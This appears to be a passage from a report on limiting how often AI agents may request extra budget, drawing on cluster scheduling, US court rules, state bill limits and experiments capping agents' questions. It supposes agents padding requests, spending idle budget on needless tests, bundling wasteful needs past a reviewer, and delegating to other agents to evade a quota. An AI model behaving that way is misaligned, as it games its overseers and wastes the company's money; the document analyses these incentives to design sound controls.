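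Borg lends the resources a job requested but isn't using to other work. It first reserves everything the job requested. After five minutes, it slowly reduces the reservation towards what the job uses plus a safety margin, and it raises the reservation quickly if use goes up. Low-priority jobs run on the freed resources, which handle about 20% of the work in a typical group of machines. If an important job then needs its full request, Borg slows down or kills the low-priority jobs.

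Reclaiming unused resources didn't remove every reason to inflate requests. Before Borg properly isolated jobs from each other, some users requested more than they needed so that other people's tasks wouldn't run on their machines. Borg could recover only part of that surplus because it kept safety margins.

An agent's unused compute can be lent in much the same way, but money is harder to get back. If a company lends an agent's idle $20 to another project and that project spends it, the company must either find another $20 or let the first agent run short. An agent that expects to run short will ask for more next time. Under a quota, the safest policy is therefore to wait until the task ends before taking money back, unless the agent can recover it without using another request.

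### Predicting needs instead of asking

Google later stopped relying on users' requests for many of its jobs. Its Autopilot system sets each job's limits from the job's past use, giving recent use more weight and adding a margin. In *Autopilot*, Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) compared the share of requested memory that went unused across 20,000 jobs, half with manual limits and half with automatic ones.

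| How the limit was set | Average share unused |
|---|---|
| Manually, with the task killed as soon as it exceeds the limit | 60% |
| Manually, with some excess tolerated while the machine has room | 46% |
| Automatically, from a weighted record of past use | 31% |
| Automatically, by machine learning | 23% |

Job owners chose how to set their limits, so the groups may differ in other ways. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Their unused share fell from 75% in the month before the switch to 20% in the month after. Jobs that Autopilot couldn't handle would be missing from this sample, though Rzadca and colleagues say that most switches succeeded. Despite the tighter limits, Autopilot also cut the number of jobs with severe memory failures by a factor of ten.

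The manual figures are similar to those in the one-request example, where about two thirds of the grant goes unspent. Yet Borg lets users change a job's limits while it runs, so a quota can't explain the surplus. Users asked for more than they needed because running short had bad consequences and adjusting the limit took effort. Removing a request quota would therefore reduce inflated requests from agents but probably not eliminate them.

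Autopilot works best for services that run for months and leave a long record, but an agent's needs change from one command to the next. An agent usually works in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that reserves a fixed share of a machine for the whole task, even while the agent waits for its language model to answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TideSand* that reserving the full share for every sandbox left one machine's processors only 23% busy on average.

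TideSand instead reserves processor capacity for one command at a time. It reserves the highest processor use reached during the sandbox's last three demanding commands, or the sandbox's full share if that peak is at least half of the share. The command waits until the machine has room. If several commands need more than predicted and overload the machine, TideSand can stop some of them, restore their sandboxes to an earlier state and run them again later. That happened to fewer than 0.5% of commands.

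In tests with coding and scientific tasks, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as full reservation. Admitting more sandboxes until the machine looked busy was also fast, but on a benchmark that rewards agents for writing faster programs, it changed the measured rewards by 77% on average, because programs ran slowly whenever other sandboxes were busy. TideSand changed them by 4% on average.

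Prediction removes the request and with it the chance to inflate it. But mistakes in TideSand are easier to correct than mistakes in a budget, because a machine can delay a command or run it again, and the processors are free once it ends. Rerunning the purchase of a $150 address file doesn't recover the money. Prediction suits compute and routine token use, but somebody still needs to decide whether one-off purchases are worthwhile.

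### Judging agents by their past requests

A reviewer can also compare what an agent asked for with what it spent. A single task is weak evidence, because half of all tasks in the one-request example cost less than $7, so an agent that correctly asks for $30 will often return more than $23. Shortfalls are a better test, because a $30 request should fall short once in twenty tasks, while a padded request of $60 would fall short only once in 400. But even an agent that asks correctly has about a 5% chance of going 59 tasks without a shortfall, so the reviewer needs dozens of similar tasks before a record without shortfalls looks suspicious.

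Basing an agent's future budget on its past spending gives it a reason to spend more. Lee and colleagues recommend a similar rule for scarce goods, dividing them according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, so that a large order no longer brings a larger share. But Cachon and Lariviere point out in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999) that retailers can then influence their future share through what they sell now.

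Penalising idle budget makes this worse. The earlier calculation, in which a penalty lowered the request from $30 to $24, assumed that the agent couldn't spend leftover budget just to avoid the penalty. If it can, it has no reason to ask for less and will run tests it doesn't need, much as government offices spend leftover money before the budget year ends. If an idle dollar costs the company one cent a day, as in the earlier stock-order example, leaving $20.50 idle for a day costs about 20 cents, while spending it on unneeded tests costs the full $20.50.

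The waste would also be hard to spot, since agents already reopen and re-edit the same files when they are stuck. Milder charges don't achieve much either. Google charged its users for what they reserved rather than what they used, and Rzadca and colleagues report that this had only a limited effect, because running short was much worse for users than paying for the surplus.

It is safer to let agents return unused budget without a penalty and to set later budgets from records that an agent can't change by spending more. Chen and colleagues fix their reference amounts before the system goes into use, so an agent that uses extra tokens doesn't get a larger budget later. That protection lasts until someone recalculates the amounts from newer runs, and they would then need to leave out runs with obvious waste.

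## Why a limit on requests leads to bundling, and how to count a bundle

Staged payment, reclaimed budget and caps on request size restrict the money in a request, but not the number of different needs an agent puts into it. If the quota counts messages, each message uses up one request, however many needs it includes.

An agent therefore has reason to bundle even when it has enough requests to ask for each need separately. Suppose the migration agent has two requests left and needs both the extra compute and the address file. If it asks for them together, it keeps one request for anything that goes wrong later.

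An agent may also bundle needs that might never arise. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the switch-over fails the first time and needs another $50 of compute. If the agent could freely ask again, it would request the $50 only after a failure, and the reviewer would grant $15 on average. An agent with few requests left instead adds the $50 to a request it is already making, and 70% of the time the money goes unused.

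### What a bundle costs the reviewer

Suppose need A is worth $10 to the company and costs $4, while need B is worth $1 and also costs $4. A reviewer who decides on them separately approves A, refuses B and gains $6 for the company. If the reviewer must approve or refuse both, approving brings $11 of value for $8 and refusing brings nothing. The reviewer therefore approves the bundle, and the gain falls to $3.

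The reviewer in this example knows exactly what both needs are worth, so the loss doesn't depend on deception or haste. The loss equals the smaller of A's surplus and B's shortfall. In the table, only the cost of B changes.

| Cost of need B | Gain if decided separately | Decision on the bundle | Gain from the bundle | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | Approve | $3 | $3 |
| $6 | $6 | Approve | $1 | $5 |
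| $9 | $6 | Refuse | $0 | $6 |

In the last row, B is so wasteful that the reviewer refuses the bundle, and the company loses A as well. The more valuable the main need is, the more waste a bundle can include and still be approved. A reviewer should therefore check the extras most carefully when the main need is obviously worth approving, which is when a busy person is least likely to read the rest of the request.

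The reviewer could threaten to refuse any request that contains a poor need. Suppose the agent values A and B as the company does and is sure that A would pass alone. Adding B raises its possible gain from $10 to $11, so B is worth adding only if the chance of losing everything is below one in eleven. But if the reviewer carries out the threat, the company loses A's $6 surplus, and it may lose the whole task if the agent has no requests left. An agent that expects the reviewer to back down will add B anyway.

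### Why some bundles save money

Needs that share a budget can also share a safety margin. Suppose a task has four independent needs, and the cost of each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of $5. To have a 95% chance of covering one need, the agent must ask for $8.22 more than the expected cost (1.645 standard deviations). Four separate budgets need margins totaling $32.90.

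If the four needs share one budget, the standard deviation of their combined cost is √(5² + 5² + 5² + 5²) = $10, because some needs will turn out cheap when others turn out expensive. The margin is then 1.645 × 10 = $16.4, half the total margin for four separate budgets. In general, pooling *n* independent and equally uncertain needs divides the total margin by √*n*.

This comparison understates the saving. If each of four separate budgets is sufficient 95% of the time, all four are sufficient only 81% of the time. Raising the 81% to 95% would take separate margins totaling about $45, compared with a margin of $16.4 for the shared budget.

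The saving doesn't depend much on the bell curve. If each cost instead follows an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the margins are $39.9 for separate budgets and $18.8 for a shared one. The saving depends more on the costs being independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5, for instance because all four needs depend on the same cloud prices, the shared margin rises from $16.4 to $26. If the costs always rise and fall together, the shared margin is $32.9 and pooling saves nothing.

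The agent must also be able to move budget from one need to another. It can do that with dollars, but it can't buy an address file with twelve unused hours. Under a contract like Ye and Tan's, with separate ceilings for tokens, searches and computing time, only needs that use the same resource can share a margin.

A reviewer can get most of this saving without an all-or-nothing choice by deciding on each need separately and letting the approved needs share one margin. The agent would estimate each need and state the margin once. If the reviewer refuses one of the four needs, the margin for the other three should be $14.2. Cutting it by a quarter, to $12.3, would leave the agent short too often. With a shared margin, though, the reviewer no longer controls how much goes to each approved need.

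### How American courts count questions

If a company wants to count a bundle as one request for each need it contains, it has to define a single need. American courts have struggled with a similar problem. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can send the other written questions, called interrogatories, that must be answered under oath. Since 1993, Rule 33 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has capped these at 25, "including all discrete subparts", unless the judge or the parties decide otherwise.

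The committee that drafted the cap explained that lawyers may not get around it by joining questions about separate subjects. But a question about a certain type of communication counts as one question, even if it asks for the time, place, people present and contents of each communication.

Bryson (2016), in *Erfindergemeinschaft UroPep GbR v. Eli Lilly and Company et al*, found this explanation "rather cryptic and largely unhelpful". Bryson was the judge in a patent dispute and had to decide how to count 18 numbered questions that UroPep had sent to Eli Lilly about its drug Cialis. Lilly argued that their subparts took the total past 25 and asked the court to strike them.

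Courts agree that numbering the subparts makes no difference, but they have tried several tests for when a subpart counts as a separate question. Some count every "discrete bit of information", which Bryson considered too strict because a single inquiry can call for many pieces. Others look for a separate line of inquiry, which Bryson thought accurate but little more than a restatement of the rule. A well-known legal treatise would treat subparts with a common theme as one question. Bryson objected that lawyers can nearly always find a common theme, so the cap would limit almost nothing.

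Bryson preferred the "related question" test, which most courts use. A subpart belongs to the main question if it is "logically or factually subsumed within and necessarily related to" it. In practice, if someone could answer the main question fully without answering the subpart, the subpart counts as a separate question. Bryson combined this test with a practical check against the purpose of the cap, which is to allow a complete answer without letting lawyers multiply their questions. Bryson added that no wording settles every case because separateness is a matter of degree.

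Lilly objected to eight of the 18 questions.

| Question | Subject | Lilly's count | Bryson's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | How Cialis treats two conditions, and who developed it | 2 each | 2 each |
| 3 | Its effect on a group of enzymes, and the design of all testing | 2 to 22 | 2 |
| 5 | Lilly's knowledge of UroPep's patent, attempts to avoid infringing it, and effects on the business | at least 3 | 3 |
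| 10 | Reasons for three patent applications, and the tests behind them | at least 6 | 1 |
| 14 | Revenues and costs for each medical use | at least 4 | 1 |
| 15 | The same figures by use, sales channel and region | at least 4 | 1 |
| 16 | Prices for each use, and reasons for changes | at least 5 | 1 |

Question 3 shows how the test works. UroPep asked how strongly Cialis inhibits one enzyme compared with eleven related ones, and how all the testing was designed. Lilly counted 22 questions, two for each of the eleven enzymes. Bryson counted the eleven comparisons as one question because the enzymes belong to one family, which UroPep could have described in general terms, and he thought being precise should not use up extra questions. He counted the test design as a second question because Lilly could fully describe the drug's effect without explaining how it had designed its tests.

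In question 10, by contrast, Bryson did not count the testing separately. UroPep had asked for Lilly's basis for filing the patent applications, and Lilly could not explain that fully without mentioning the tests that supported them.

By Lilly's lowest figures, the 18 questions came to 38. Bryson counted 23, which was within the limit, and rejected Lilly's motion.

Bryson also quoted an earlier court's warning that counting every subpart could restrict lawyers too much, or could lead judges to raise the limit automatically whenever someone asked. If judges always raise the limit, it no longer restricts anything, and they still have to handle the requests to raise it.

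Strict counting didn't prevent disputes in Maine. According to the notes in the Maine Judicial Branch's *Rule 33. Interrogatories to Parties*, the state's limit of 30 questions dates from 1959, and its drafters meant every question to count, even one that depended on another. The state dropped the limit in 1981 because courts had interpreted it inconsistently, it had not spared people burdensome questions, and judges were spending more and more time on motions about the count. Maine restored the limit in 1999, counting each distinct subpart as a question, to encourage lawyers to ask simple, direct questions.

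Counting also takes work under the more lenient federal test. Bryson's order is 15 pages long, and nobody would put that much effort into a budget request that takes two minutes to review.

### A counting test for budget requests

Courts developed the related-question test for questions in lawsuits, not for spending, but it can be adapted to budget requests by asking whether need B would still be worth considering if the reviewer refused need A. If so, the two needs count as two requests, but if B would lose its purpose without A, they count as one.

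The US House of Representatives has a closer precedent. Any member can demand separate votes on the parts of certain proposals if one part could still stand after the House rejected another, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Practice*. For example, the House has voted separately on each article of an impeachment. But members could not split a resolution that adjourned the House and authorised it to receive messages from the president during the break, because the authorisation would make no sense without the adjournment.

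The presiding officer decides only whether the parts can stand alone, not whether they are good ideas. A company could divide the work in the same way by having a program or a junior employee count the parts and the reviewer judge their merits.

The migration agent's three needs would count as two requests. If the reviewer refused the extra compute, the company could still use the address file to fill in missing postcodes in the old database, so the file counts separately. The twelve extra hours are for a switch-over that cannot happen until the copying is complete. They would have no purpose without the compute, so the hours and the compute count as one request.

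Bryson's point about precision also applies to counting requests. An agent should not use up a second request by splitting its $200 of compute into $120 for copying and $80 for checking. If every line counted as a separate request, the agent would do better to write "data preparation, $350", and the reviewer would have to guess that this included an address file.

The test misses extras that depend on the main need. Suppose the agent adds a $40 monitoring service for the copying. The service would be useless without the compute, so the two count as one request, but the reviewer may well want the compute without the monitoring. The company could also ask whether the compute would still be worth buying without the monitoring. That would catch the extra, but it would make nearly every optional item a separate request and bring back the problems of strict counting. It is better to let the reviewer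 refuse part of a single request.

### Approving line by line

Under itemised approval, the agent lists each need with its cost and reason, and the reviewer decides on each line. In the earlier example, the reviewer approves A, refuses B and gains the full $6. The agent still has reason to bundle, but the reviewer no longer has to accept B in order to approve A.

Itemised approval takes more of the reviewer's time. If judging B takes 50 cents' worth of that time and refusing it saves $3, reading the extra line is worthwhile as long as more than one bundle in six contains a need like B. The agent should also mark which lines depend on others, or the reviewer might approve twelve more hours for a switch-over after refusing the compute it requires.

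If an agent itemises twenty unjustified needs in one message, the reviewer has as many chances to approve one by mistake as if the agent had sent twenty separate messages. A quota that counts only messages therefore also needs a limit on the number of lines.

| What uses up a request | How the reviewer decides | Requests the migration agent uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message | On the whole message | 1 | A valuable need can carry a wasteful one |
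| Each message | Line by line | 1 | The agent can list any number of needs |
| Each separate need | Line by line | 2 | People may disagree about the count |
| Each line | Line by line | 3 | Agents gain by being vague |

For most companies, the most practical choice is to count messages, decide on each line separately and limit the number of lines, because nobody has to argue about what counts as a separate need. Counting separate needs makes more sense if the company worries more about persuasion than about reviewing time. It then has to set a higher quota, because an agent with one request left could not get both the compute and the address file, even if the reviewer wanted to approve both.

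### Limits on bills in state legislatures

Some American state legislatures limit how many bills each member may introduce, much as a request quota limits an agent. Many states also restrict bundling. In *The Single-Subject Rule*, Briffault (2019) counts 43 state constitutions with some requirement that a law stick to one subject.

These rules mainly target riders and logrolling. A rider is a provision that could not pass on its own, so its supporters attach it to a bill that probably will. Need B in the earlier example is a rider. Logrolling combines proposals that each lack a majority, so that their combined supporters form a majority.

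Logrolling can lead a committee to approve a bundle of requests that it would reject one by one. This can't happen with a single reviewer who knows what each need is worth, because two needs that each lose money also lose money together. Suppose three managers vote on budget requests, and one proposal would bring the first manager's department $3 but cost the other two departments $2 each. It fails by two votes to one. So does a second proposal that would bring the second manager's department $3 and cost the other two $2 each. If the proposals are bundled, the first two departments gain $1 each and the third loses $4, so the bundle passes by two votes to one even though the company loses $2.

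Single-subject rules are hard to enforce because nobody has found a clear definition of a subject. Briffault quotes a Michigan court's remark that lawmakers could split virtually any statute into several bills, and a Pennsylvania court's that any two subjects have something in common if one steps back far enough. Courts have mostly sided with the legislature.

In Minnesota, whose constitution has such a rule, one health and human services bill combined 89 smaller bills in 870 pages. According to the Minnesota Legislature's *Lawmakers and omnibus bills*, combining bills saves a lot of voting time, but members must accept provisions they oppose to get those they want, sometimes with only minutes to read the final text. Courts there have required only a "mere filament" connecting a bill's contents to its title, and a title such as "An act relating to state government" can cover almost anything.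 A company that let its agents bundle any needs "relating to the migration" would have the same problem.

### Whether bill limits make bills bigger

If quotas cause bundling, a limit on bills should produce longer bills or bills that cover more issues. Several people with experience of legislatures say it does. In a floor debate of the Nebraska Legislature (1996), Senator Wesely recalled that under an earlier limit, members had packed more issues into each bill and could hide things more easily. Wesely had already warned in the Nebraska Legislature (1986) that five bills would become one and that the public would find it harder to follow. Wesely opposed bill limits both times and offered no figures.

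Nebraska already required each bill to have a single subject, so it combined a quota with a ban on bundling. Another senator in the Nebraska Legislature (1986) debate argued that under both rules, members would put their ideas into amendments, which take more time than separate bills. An agent that can neither bundle nor ask again might do something similar, such as asking to change the purpose of an earlier grant.

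*Inside the Legislative Process*, a 1990s survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, found bill limits in 21 chambers. Most respondents said the limits had reduced the number of bills. The survey also mentions the risk of broad "Christmas tree" bills, to which many members attach their own provisions, but gives no data on them.

In December 2024, both chambers of the California Legislature set a limit of 35 bills per member for each two-year session, down from 50 in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate. According to CalMatters (2024), 24 of the 80 Assembly members and 19 of the 40 senators had reached or exceeded the old limits in the previous session. Members could exceed them with a waiver. Alex Vassar of the California State Library predicted in CapRadio's *California Legislature sets new limit for how many bills lawmakers can file* (2024) that some members would respond with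 bigger bills that each dealt with two issues.

The number of bills did fall. The table adds up the yearly Assembly figures in Micheli's *A Historic Look at Bill Introductions in the California Legislature* (2026).

| Session | Limit per Assembly member | Assembly bills |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 30 | 2,766 |
| 2015–16 | 30 | 2,915 |
| 2017–18 | 50 | 3,264 |
| 2019–20 | 50 | 3,374 |
| 2021–22 | 50 | 2,976 |
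| 2023–24 | 50 | 3,291 |
| 2025–26 | 35 | 2,737 |

The number of bills introduced rose by 12% when the Assembly raised the limit in 2017 and fell by 17% when it lowered the limit again. The limit therefore seems to affect how many bills members introduce. Other causes matter too, since the number fell almost as low in 2021–22, under the limit of 50, as in 2015–16, under the limit of 30.

They cannot show whether members dropped their weaker ideas or moved them into the remaining bills. No published study appears to have measured whether California's cut, or any other bill limit, led members to write longer bills or merge them.

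Length alone would be poor evidence of bundling. *Historical Information on Specific Legislative Rules and Constitutional Provisions* (King, 2026) reports that Colorado has limited each legislator to five bills a year since 1991, with exceptions such as appropriations bills. The Common Sense Institute (2026), a think tank, measured the complexity of the state's new laws by the number of words in their official summaries. The average for 2025 was 26% higher than for 2012 to 2018, although the limit had not changed.

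A better study would compare California members who had reached the old limit with those who had not, since the cut mainly restricts the first group. If only the first group's bills began to cover more unrelated matters, the lower limit would be the likely cause. Experiments that cap how many questions a language model may ask provide more direct evidence about AI agents.

### Borrowing someone else's quota

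Legislators can also get round a limit without making their bills bigger. In 2024, Nebraska adopted a limit of 20 bills a year per senator. Nebraska Public Media's *Senators keep restrictions on bills, consider prison changes* (2025) reports that Senator Terrell McKinney, who had reached the limit, described how to introduce a 21st bill. A colleague would introduce the bill, McKinney would sign on as co-sponsor, and the colleague would then withdraw.

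In California's legislature, a senator who takes over a colleague's bill must count it towards the limit, but an Assembly member need not (Micheli, 2025, *How Many Bills Could We See in the 2026 Session?*). An Assembly member who has reached the limit can therefore ask a colleague to introduce a bill and then take it over.

An agent that can delegate work to other agents could do the same if each of them had its own quota. The migration agent could hand the postcodes to a second agent, which would use its own quota to request the address file. To prevent this, the company should set one quota for the whole task and count every agent's requests towards it.

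## What language-model agents do when their questions are capped

The closest evidence on how AI agents respond to a quota comes from customer service, where agents ask users questions instead of asking a reviewer for money. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues at Columbia University and Oracle capped agents at one, two or three optional questions per task and compared them with agents that could ask freely.

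### Counting and capping the questions

Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on 382 tasks in four settings: customer support for a retailer, an airline and a phone company, and an online shop where the agent buys a product for someone. Each model attempted every task three times under each cap. Another language model played the user, opening with a vague request and giving details only when the agent asked. In the shop, for example, the user might ask for milk and cream without mentioning dietary requirements, package size or a price limit, though the agent's score depended on meeting all of them.

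The cap applied to messages, however many questions each one contained. Exchanges that the company's rules required, such as checking the user's identity, didn't count toward it unless the agent added an optional question. A language model decided which messages counted. On 100 test cases, it agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

The agents' instructions stated the cap and advised them to use their questions where the answer would change what they did. Once an agent reached the cap, the program blocked any further optional questions and instructed it to continue with the information it had.

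### What the caps cost

The table shows average scores out of 100. The last column shows what share of the benefit from asking questions the agents kept under each cap.

| Cap on messages | Average score | Share of uncapped score | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| No questions allowed | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

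Agents that couldn't ask anything scored 35.4, and asking added another 14 points. A cap of one question lost half of those 14 points, even though agents under the cap kept 86% of the total score. Someone judging a quota on budget requests should likewise leave out the tasks that the starting budget covers, because no quota can harm those.

The loss varied widely between settings. In the online shop, a cap of one kept 93% of the gain from asking, compared with 20% to 35% in the three support settings. Uncapped agents in the shop sent only 1.3 optional messages per task, so the cap removed fewer of them. The simulated shopper also answered several questions at once, so one message could get much of the information that would otherwise have taken two.

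The questions that the caps removed were worth less than average. Zhang and colleagues counted each message as one to three units of attention, with more units for messages that were hard to read or not worth sending. Uncapped agents gained about 3.5 points per unit on average, but only 1.8 points per unit from the extra questions they asked beyond a cap of three.

Capping agents' questions reduced the demand on the user's attention much more than asking agents to be sparing. Telling them in the prompt that every question took up the user's time reduced that demand by 16%, while caps of three, two and one questions reduced it by 36%, 52% and 73%.

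### How much the agents bundled

Agents with tighter caps put more questions in each message, as their incentives would suggest.

| Cap on messages | Messages per task | Separate questions per task | Questions per message | Messages with more than one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 5.39 | 1.90 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 3.68 | 1.94 | 55.2% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 2.85 | 1.97 | 57.7% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.74 | 2.07 | 64.1% |

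But the extra bundling recovered only about 4% of the questions that agents would otherwise have lost under caps of one, two and three. Under a cap of one, agents sent 0.84 messages containing 1.74 questions. At the uncapped rate of 1.90 questions per message, those messages would have contained 1.59 questions, so the extra bundling recovered 0.15 of the 3.8 questions that would otherwise have been lost.

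Some of that small rise may come from which messages the cap removed rather than from a change in how agents wrote them. Caps mostly removed messages from later in the conversation. Requests for missing information made up 76% of optional messages without a cap and 94% under a cap of one. Most of the other messages sent without a cap suggested something the user might want. If requests for information usually contain more questions than suggestions do, the average would rise even if agents wrote each message as before. The counts of separate questions are also a language model's estimates. The human annotators checked whether a message should count towards the cap, but not how many questions it contained.

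More than half of the messages contained several questions even without a cap, so a quota isn't the main reason agents bundle questions. Agents may also have bundled only a little more under the cap because they couldn't foresee what they would need to ask later. The migration agent would have the same difficulty, since it discovers the missing postcodes only halfway through the job.

Announcing a cap can also make agents ask more. In the online shop, agents told that they had three questions required 10% more attention from the user than agents with no cap. Blocking questions can only reduce the attention required, so the increase must have come from the announcement. Llama-4-Maverick, which asked the shopper almost nothing when uncapped, sent 0.36 more messages per task under the cap of three and scored 3.3 points higher. An agent that rarely asks for more budget might similarly ask more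 often if told it has a quota of three. That would help if the agent had been giving up on tasks too early, but otherwise it would only add to the reviewer's work.

### Checking a question before it counts

Zhang and colleagues also tried having the agent's own model review each question before it reached the user. The reviewing model had access to a record of the user's earlier answers, and it blocked questions that the user had already answered or that the agent could look up. Under the same caps, agents with this check sent 11% fewer messages, scored 0.8 points lower, and did not bundle questions more than agents without it.

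With the record of earlier answers, the check led agents to drop 20% of their least useful questions but only 5% of their most useful ones. Without the record, it removed useful and useless questions at similar rates. Even with the record, the check made a serious mistake in the shop, where it treated the sizes listed on a product page as the size the shopper wanted and blocked the question. A similar check on budget requests could catch needs that an earlier grant already covers, but it would have to distinguish money available to the company from money approved for the task.

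### Differences between models

The same cap affected the eight models very differently. The table shows how many points each model gained from being allowed to ask.

| Model | Gain without a cap | Gain under a cap of three |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 29.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 23.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6 | 12.2 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.9 | 6.8 |
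| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2.5 | 4.5 |

GPT-6-Astra lost almost nothing under a cap of three, while Grok-4.3 lost more than half its gain. Models that asked more did not necessarily benefit more. On the phone company's tasks, uncapped GPT-4.1 sent 5.7 optional messages per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra sent 1.6 and gained 31.9.

Even a model that asks good questions can do worse under a very tight cap. On those same tasks, GPT-6-Astra succeeded 65% of the time with one question, 78% with two and 84% with three. If one unit of attention is worth three points, GPT-6-Astra, Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B did best with two or three questions, and the other five models did best with one. But choosing the best cap for each model gained less than one point over giving them all two questions. A company that replaces its model should therefore recheck the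 cap, though it may not need a separate one for every model.

### Research tasks and more forthcoming users

Caps helped less on research tasks, where five models had to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The user remembered between two and twenty further clues but left them out of the opening request. Averaged over caps of one to eight, agents used only 16% less of the user's attention and lost 3.1 of their 32.7 points. In customer service, caps of one to three reduced attention use by 54% on average, for a loss of 4.7 points. If a unit of attention is valued at three points, only the customer-service caps were worthwhile.

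The saving was smaller partly because the caps were looser. The user also gave one clue per question, so agents had less to gain from combining questions than they did in the shop. Whether bundling can make up for a quota therefore depends on how the other side answers. A reviewer who decides on each item in a request can approve several in one reply, just as the shopper could answer several questions at once.

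How much a cap harms performance also depends on how much the user says without being asked. In a smaller test on 60 support tasks, a cap of one question cut GPT-6-Astra's success rate from 78% to 58% when users gave details only on request. When users followed the benchmark's original instructions, which led uncapped agents to ask far less, the same cap cut it only from 88% to 86%. A company could probably reduce the harm from a tight quota on budget requests in the same way, by telling the agent at the start what it will and won't pay for. If the company told the migration agent that it never buys address data, the agent wouldn't waste a request on the file.

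### When more questions stop helping

Removing a cap doesn't always improve results. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a separate small model whose only job was to ask the user questions when the agent's last action revealed that something was missing. They varied the maximum number of questions on retail and airline tasks.

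The agent succeeded about 15% of the time without questions and more than 21% of the time with a moderate limit on questions. Higher limits brought no further gain, and success on airline tasks fell. A limit of two questions shortened the conversations but didn't raise the success rate, which rose steadily as the limit went from six to sixteen.

Deng and colleagues attribute the decline to the clutter that unnecessary answers add to the agent's record of the conversation. A grant of $200 adds almost no text, so clutter is a weak reason to limit budget requests. Another model asked the questions in this experiment, so the agent didn't decide how to use the allowance. The result is therefore evidence about how many answers are useful, but not about how an agent behaves when it knows its requests are limited.

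### Enforcing a cap and announcing it

Zhang and colleagues announced every cap they enforced, so their results combine the effect of having fewer questions with the effect of knowing about the limit. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separated these effects for token budgets. They had a coding model repair 136 short programs, four times each under each condition. The cap allowed roughly two attempts per program.

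Some agents received a sentence stating the budget. Others received an unrelated sentence of similar length, which said the task was one item in a batch of automated evaluations. This controlled for the effect of adding any sentence.

| Condition | Runs that repaired the program | Tokens per repair |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No cap, budget stated anyway | 76.5% | 12,136 |
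| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap cut the success rate by 20 percentage points and the tokens per repair by a factor of twelve. Compared with a silent cap, adding an unrelated sentence raised the success rate by 7.2 points and announcing the cap raised it by 4.4, so knowing the budget seems to have added nothing. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.8-point difference runs from 6.2 points in favour of the unrelated sentence to 0.7 in favour of the announcement. Telling agents their remaining budget after every attempt didn't help either.

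The unrelated sentence may have had its own effect, since it mentioned an evaluation and Nabi and colleagues tried only one wording. There are two reasons to expect a bigger effect from announcing a quota on requests. First, an agent can't easily count its own tokens but can count its remaining requests, and Nabi and colleagues suggest that knowing the limit may matter more when the agent can keep count. Second, the repair agents had no way to ask for more, while an agent that knows it has one budget request left can respond by asking for a larger amount.

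Telling search agents about their budget has had better results. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini-2.5-Pro made 13.8 searches per task when allowed 30 and 14.2 when allowed 100. Neither limit came close to restricting it, and raising the limit barely changed its accuracy. Agents that could see their budget made better use of it. However, in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) describe those gains as coming from large models that were also given strategies for planning and checking their work.

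### Agents trained under a budget

An agent that has only read about a cap may behave differently from one that has learned from hitting it. Lamb and colleagues trained language models to operate everyday apps by writing short programs. In one version, each task had a limited number of steps, but a single step could include several app calls. The agents saw their total and remaining budget at every step, and their instructions advised them to combine calls.

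Agents whose training rewarded only success made about one call per step, whatever the budget. Three groups trained with rewards that discouraged overspending learned to bundle calls, and they bundled more when they had fewer steps. They made 1.5 to 1.6 calls per step when they had 32 steps, and about 1.9 when they had 10.

These averages cover only the runs that stayed within budget. Runs that put more calls in each step are more likely to stay within a tight budget, so selection alone could raise the average. But the average didn't rise for the agents trained only on success, whose runs were selected the same way, so selection probably isn't the main cause.

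An agent can combine calls in a program more easily than it can decide which of its needs to combine in a budget request, and nobody has to approve the calls. Still, agents trained under a request quota will probably bundle their requests more than the agents Zhang and colleagues studied, which had only been told about a cap. Trained agents may also inflate their requests more if training penalises unfinished tasks more than unused budget.

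### A test for request quotas

None of these experiments let agents ask for more budget. A question has no amount that an agent could inflate, and a user who wants the right product has little reason to refuse an answer. Parkinson and colleagues propose something closer to a request quota for access rights, in which each further request uses more of a limited allowance. When that allowance runs out, the system is designed to bundle requests and send them to the owner as one. They leave open how well this would work in practice.

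A designer could measure the effects directly by running the same tasks under three kinds of condition:

- **No quota.** The agent may ask as often as it likes.
- **Hidden quota.** The program refuses requests beyond the limit, but the agent learns of the limit only from the first such refusal.
- **Announced quota.** The agent knows the limit from the start.

Quotas of one, two, three and six requests would make nine conditions. Agents that get no announcement should get an unrelated sentence instead, as in the token-budget experiment. A program should review the requests by the same approval rules throughout, since a human reviewer might become stricter as requests grow. Every agent also needs the same instruction that unspent money has a cost, because otherwise it could reasonably ask for the maximum even without a quota.

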